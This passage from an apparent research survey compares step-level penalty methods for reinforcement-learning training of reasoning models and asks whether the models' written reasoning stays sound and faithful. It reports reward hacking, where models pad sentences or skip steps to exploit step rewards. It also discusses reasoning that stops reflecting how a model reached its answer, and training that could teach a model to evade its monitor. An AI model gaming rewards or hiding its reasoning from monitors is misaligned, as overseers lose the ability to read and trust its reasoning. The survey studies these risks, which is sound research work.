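SRaR's 14 points shrink to about three, and the four methods look rather similar. All 15 of these comparisons favour the localised version. This agreement is more persuasive than any single comparison, because most of the differences are small enough that a second training run could reverse them. But the comparisons aren't independent, since some share a baseline, and CAPO and VPPO benefit from having their versions chosen after the results were known.

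A strong teacher can also help in simpler ways, such as by writing solutions for the student to imitate. Han and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.4% on mathematics with imitation, 61.7% with GRPO and 64.6% with Cliff. For Phi-4-mini, the scores were 50.3%, 49.8% and 51.5%, so Cliff's lead over imitation was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for Qwen3-4B. On-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's token probabilities to guide the student on its own responses, did worse than Cliff for both students.

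Imitating a much better teacher can improve a model far more than any localised penalty has. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while one of the same size that imitated R1's responses reached 72.6%. Imitation can't take a model far beyond its teacher, so localised penalties are more interesting for models that have no better teacher. But those models also have the least reliable judges, except on tasks with a proof checker or labels the model can produce itself.

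Extra computation is a smaller concern for the methods that need one quick judgement per response. VPPO's extra tenth of runtime would give GRPO only a tenth more training steps, which probably wouldn't close the gap. The concern is more serious for SRPO. ProVer gave GRPO as many extra runs as its own method used and found no benefit. Few of the other studies include such a test.

No experiment directly compares several localised methods on the same model, problems and judge, with repeated training runs. VPPO and Cliff would be good candidates for such a comparison because they differ mainly in whether they reward the correct prefix or only avoid penalising it. Adding a section mask or a reset would show whether those methods contribute anything beyond a good label.

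The models in the table are also fairly small, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Larger models make fewer careless errors and often write much longer responses. In a longer response, a penalty on the whole response would fall on more correct steps, but the faulty step would also be harder to find. Liu and colleagues worked at Tencent and Han and colleagues at Amazon, but both groups tested small open models, so their results don't show whether any leading laboratory uses localised penalties to train the models it sells. The nearest thing to evidence from production training is DeepSeek's January 2025 account of its abandoned PRM experiments, which concerns an older kind of process reward.

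## Whether the reasoning becomes sounder

Nearly all the gains compared so far are in accuracy, but a response can reach the right answer through a wrong step, and training then makes that step more likely. Suppose the earlier problem asked for the smallest value of x + 4/x when x is at least 1 instead of at least 3. A model that derives the lower bound of 4 and answers 4 without checking whether equality is possible would now be right, because x = 2 is allowed. Training would then reward the same omission that made its answer wrong in the original problem.

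Most methods that split responses still reward wrong steps in responses that reach the correct answer. VPPO and Cliff divide only the wrong responses, so a wrong step in a correct response gets the same advantage as the sound steps around it. The earlier first-error method that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline also gives every correct answer the full reward. By Xie, Zhao and colleagues' count, nearly a fifth of the steps in correct responses are wrong but rewarded in this way. Their method, SRaR, can penalise such steps, and its Faithful Reasoning Rate rose, though on a small sample.

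### The first controlled comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two main ways. With outcome feedback, the model wrote many solutions and learned to imitate those with right answers. With process feedback, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. Annotators then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each trained model to measure the trace error, which is the share with at least one wrong step.

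At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The table gives error rates in per cent. The lower figure in brackets includes only errors that both annotators marked, and the upper figure includes errors that either marked.

| Training | Choice of solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
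| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Outcome feedback | Reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Solutions picked by the reward model | Reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |

Outcome feedback lowered final-answer accuracy by less than two points but roughly doubled or tripled the trace error. The ranges overlap, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. In one solution with a correct answer, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and then multiplied by 2, as the problem required.

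The last row is surprising because the reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may hold only in subjects like mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

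In all of these runs, the model only imitated selected solutions, so the results support supervising the steps but don't test a penalty.

A step reward can also raise accuracy while making the reasoning worse. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K using GRPO. When rewarded for the share of steps that matched the reference calculations, the model solved 63.7% of the problems, compared with 53.8% under an outcome reward. But in a sample of 45 responses, only 22% were logically valid, compared with 40% under the outcome reward. (The abstract reports the opposite, but the results table clearly shows the lower share for the step reward.) A step can contain the expected number and still contradict the step before it. Giving the outcome a tenth of the weight in the reward raised the valid share to 60%, with an accuracy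 of 61.1%.

### FAPO's penalty for flawed right answers

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, penalise correct answers with flawed reasoning, which they call flawed positives. They first used Qwen3-32B to check correct responses from three models, and it flagged 20% to 40% of the responses as flawed. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outcomes alone, accuracy rose steadily but the share of flawed positives stayed at about 30%.

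FAPO gives a reward of 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. If a group of eight responses has one sound, two flawed and five wrong, the mean reward is −0.5. The advantages are +2.12 for the sound response, +0.71 for the flawed ones and −0.71 for the wrong ones, so the flawed responses are still reinforced. If the model later produces five sound responses, two flawed and one wrong, the mean is +0.5 and the flawed responses get −0.71. Flawed responses start to be penalised when sound responses outnumber wrong ones. The idea is that reaching the right answer through flawed reasoning helps a model that has no better method, but should disappear once the model has one.

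Ding and colleagues trained the detector, a model with 4 billion parameters, to locate the first error, but the penalty covers the whole response, including its sound steps. They also tried a reward proportional to the share of steps before the first error, but the reasoning model learned to skip all steps except those it had high confidence in, whereas under VPPO it added steps.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B. The baseline uses the same version of GRPO without the penalty.

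| Benchmark | Accuracy (%), baseline → FAPO | Flawed share of right answers (%), by Qwen3-32B | Flawed right answers, by human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 → 42.4 | 15.5 → 7.1 | 4 of 20 → 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 → 33.5 | 10.9 → 1.7 | 1 of 20 → 0 of 20 |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.0 → 53.1 | 45.7 → 42.0 | 10 of 20 → 7 of 20 |

Accuracy and soundness improved together. But Qwen3-32B, which judged soundness, also labelled the detector's training data, so a model that had learned to make errors Qwen3-32B misses would also seem sounder. The human check avoids that problem, but its fall from 15 to 9 flawed responses out of 60 could be due to chance.

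Human reviewers found flawed reasoning in half of the baseline's correct answers on GPQA, a multiple-choice test. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) explains why such questions are a poor source of outcome rewards. When there are only a few options, a model can often reach the right one through bad reasoning, especially if the others are easy to eliminate. Adding more wrong options and making them harder to eliminate reduces the problem.

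Ding and colleagues also varied when training switches from rewarding flawed answers to penalising them. The 7B model scored 32.1 without the penalty, 34.6 when the switch came at two sound responses for every wrong one, 36.8 at equal numbers, and 39.6 at one sound response for every two wrong ones. (The penalty sizes listed beside these ratios don't fit the paper's formula, so it is safer to rely on the ratios.) Penalising flawed answers earlier worked better, which weakens the case for rewarding them at first.

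The detector's prompt makes no exception for errors that the response later corrects. Ding and colleagues think this is partly desirable, because a model that can solve a problem directly shouldn't need a long detour. FAPO's responses did become shorter, but the same penalty discourages the model from acknowledging its mistakes in writing.

### Two methods called FaithRL

Two methods published in February 2026 share the name FaithRL. Both train models to answer questions from supplied documents and count a step as faithful if the documents support it. In other work, "faithful" usually means that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Neither method measures this.

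Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, first tested a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions about news articles. The model gave a supported answer 67.4% of the time, but the documents supported every sentence of its reasoning in only 6% of responses. Many of those sentences were asides, so the researchers also traced the chain of sentences that most affected the answer. The documents fully supported that chain in 39.1% of responses.

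If the answer is right, their method uses a small checking model to give each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the documents support it and −1 if they don't. If the answer is wrong, all the reasoning gets −1. This is nearly the reverse of VPPO and Cliff. A second component does help sound openings in wrong responses. It cuts a response at its first unsupported sentence and has the model try again from there, so the shared opening gets credit from both attempts.

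In correct responses, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 6.1% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. These sentences were judged by a different model, Qwen3-32B, so the result doesn't depend only on the checker used in training. Under plain GRPO, by contrast, the DeepSeek model's answers became better supported during training while its reasoning became less well supported. For each of three models, answer scores on five benchmarks were 2.2 to 2.5 points above those of the best competing method.

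To test whether unsupported sentences matter when the answer is right, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on such sentences. The DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of these questions and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. Those rates are inflated because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time. After training that penalised only the faulty step, the DeepSeek model gave supported answers to 69.3% of the questions, compared with 52.9% after GRPO.

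When trained with the sentence reward alone, the model easily exploited it by writing supported sentences that added nothing or by making sentences longer. Nie and colleagues therefore added penalties for too many sentences and for long ones. The DeepSeek model's average answer score fell from 56.8 to 44.7 without the penalty on the number of sentences, and to 32.7 without the penalty on their length. Training collapsed when both were removed.

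The other method, by Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, is a mask that works in both directions. Let V be 1 for a step that uses only the evidence required for the question and 0 for any other step. Each token's advantage is multiplied by

$$M = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)V + \alpha & \text{if the response's advantage is positive} \\ (1-\alpha)(1-V) + \alpha & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

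The best setting was α = 0, where M is either 0 or 1. In the four-response example, an unsupported step in the right response would then get 0 instead of +1.73, so the mask withholds the step's reward but doesn't penalise it. A supported step in a wrong response would get 0 instead of −0.58.

Gui and colleagues combine the mask with an outcome reward that discourages guessing. If the original model answers correctly at rate x₀ and falsely at rate y₀, a right answer scores y₀, a false one scores −x₀, and declining an answerable question scores 0. With x₀ = 59.2% and y₀ = 16.3%, as for Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only if the guess has at least a 78% chance of being right. The table gives averages over three benchmarks for this model, in per cent.

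| Training | Right answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| GRPO with the mask | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| GRPO with the new outcome reward | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| Both | 82.4 | 7.3 |

During training with the full method, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while under GRPO it hardly changed. Used alone, the mask lowered accuracy by 5 points. Xu and colleagues suggested a similar trade-off between rigour and right answers for RULES. With the new outcome reward in place, adding the mask improved both columns. The method also needs training data in which someone has marked the evidence required for each question, and few subjects have such data.

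### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Sound reasoning is of limited use as an explanation if the model would have given the same answer without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, propose two measures of this link. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after k tokens and makes the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T the probability after all T tokens, then

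$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that is 90% sure of its answer from the first token onwards has a CIR of 0. If it instead gives that answer a probability of 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second half, its CIR is about 0.18, using natural logarithms.

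The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether another model can follow the argument. Software first removes the stated answer from the reasoning. A verifier, GPT-4o mini, then answers twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question together. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct, so a false step that determines the answer can score highly on both.

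Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, using only outcome rewards. Training generally raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning was about 5 points more accurate than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, it was 18 points less accurate. On many of the tasks with low CIR and SR, the model trained to reason had probably learned to find the answer directly, without needing the reasoning, so low values don't mean that it was hiding anything.

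Training can also strengthen the link. On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, Yu and colleagues first had the model imitate 64 worked explanations, with the answers left out, from a stronger model. After the same reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. In another experiment, they added CIR or SR to the outcome reward for the whole response. Rewarding one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. The gains in SR remained when software also removed any restatement of the question, so the model hadn't merely copied the question into its reasoning.

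A related method, described in *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), whose first author is not the Han of Cliff, rewards reasoning that helps a separate model. One model writes the reasoning and a second, fixed model writes the answer. Half of the reward depends on that answer. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning multiplied by the change the reasoning makes to the second model's success rate. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised average mathematics accuracy by 0.8 to 4.5 points for three models. Oddly, because the score and the change are multiplied, reasoning that lowers the success rate receives a larger penalty when its quality score is higher.

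### The dispute over rewarding reasoning text

People who oversee AI systems want to read a model's reasoning to see how it reached a decision, but they disagree about whether training should reward or penalise that text at all.

*Deliberative Credit Assignment* proposes rewarding only the reasoning steps that contributed to the solution. A second model reads each response and identifies those steps. The outcome has already set the size of the reward, so the model being trained has little to gain by impressing the reviewer, which can only redistribute it. If the written steps are the ones the model used, the credit goes to the right steps and the model learns quickly. If they aren't, the credit is partly noise. The proposal predicts that honest reasoning will become more common over many updates because it goes with faster learning.

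The proposal is theoretical and has two weak points. If every token in a useful step gets a fixed reward, a response with more text judged useful receives a larger total update, so the method must explicitly hold the total constant. The more serious problem is that the reviewer sees only the text, so a convincing explanation that the model wrote after settling on its answer would earn the same credit as the real reasoning. Slower learning would hurt the developer, but no single update would make the model less likely to write such an explanation.

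The opposing view is that a model's written reasoning may stop reflecting how it reached its answer when the text is under training pressure. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever text accompanies a rewarded answer, whether or not the text produced it. Once a model can find the answer directly, it may keep writing out reasoning only because of earlier training. This can happen even when only outcomes are rewarded, and Yu and colleagues' low CIR scores are what one would expect if it did. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself adds a further risk, because the model can change what it writes without changing how it reaches its answer. Experiments have found that such pressure can make reasoning less informative.

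A 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, quoted in *Deliberative Credit Assignment*, recommends that developers of leading models consider how their training decisions affect the ability to monitor reasoning. The group includes researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the recommendation doesn't commit those companies, and it doesn't rule out step-level rewards.

How much harm training pressure does probably depends on what it targets. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) places methods on a scale. Outcome rewards put no pressure on what the reasoning contains, and length penalties affect how much the model writes but not what it writes about. A penalty on a faulty step goes further because it depends on content. But it targets a false statement, and in mathematics the answer check still rewards a model that reasons correctly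 over one that merely avoids criticism.

Some researchers try to train for informative reasoning directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training that makes the information behind an answer pass through the written reasoning, with promising results. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) aims to make reasoning easier to monitor without using a monitor's verdicts as feedback, since that could teach the model to evade that monitor.

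Whether confining a penalty to a single span changes how much the answer depends on the written reasoning seems to be an open question. The studies of RULES, VPPO and Cliff measured accuracy, and the FAPO study and the two FaithRL studies also measured soundness or support, but none of them reports this dependence. Measuring CIR on the same problems in models trained with and without a confined penalty would test this directly.
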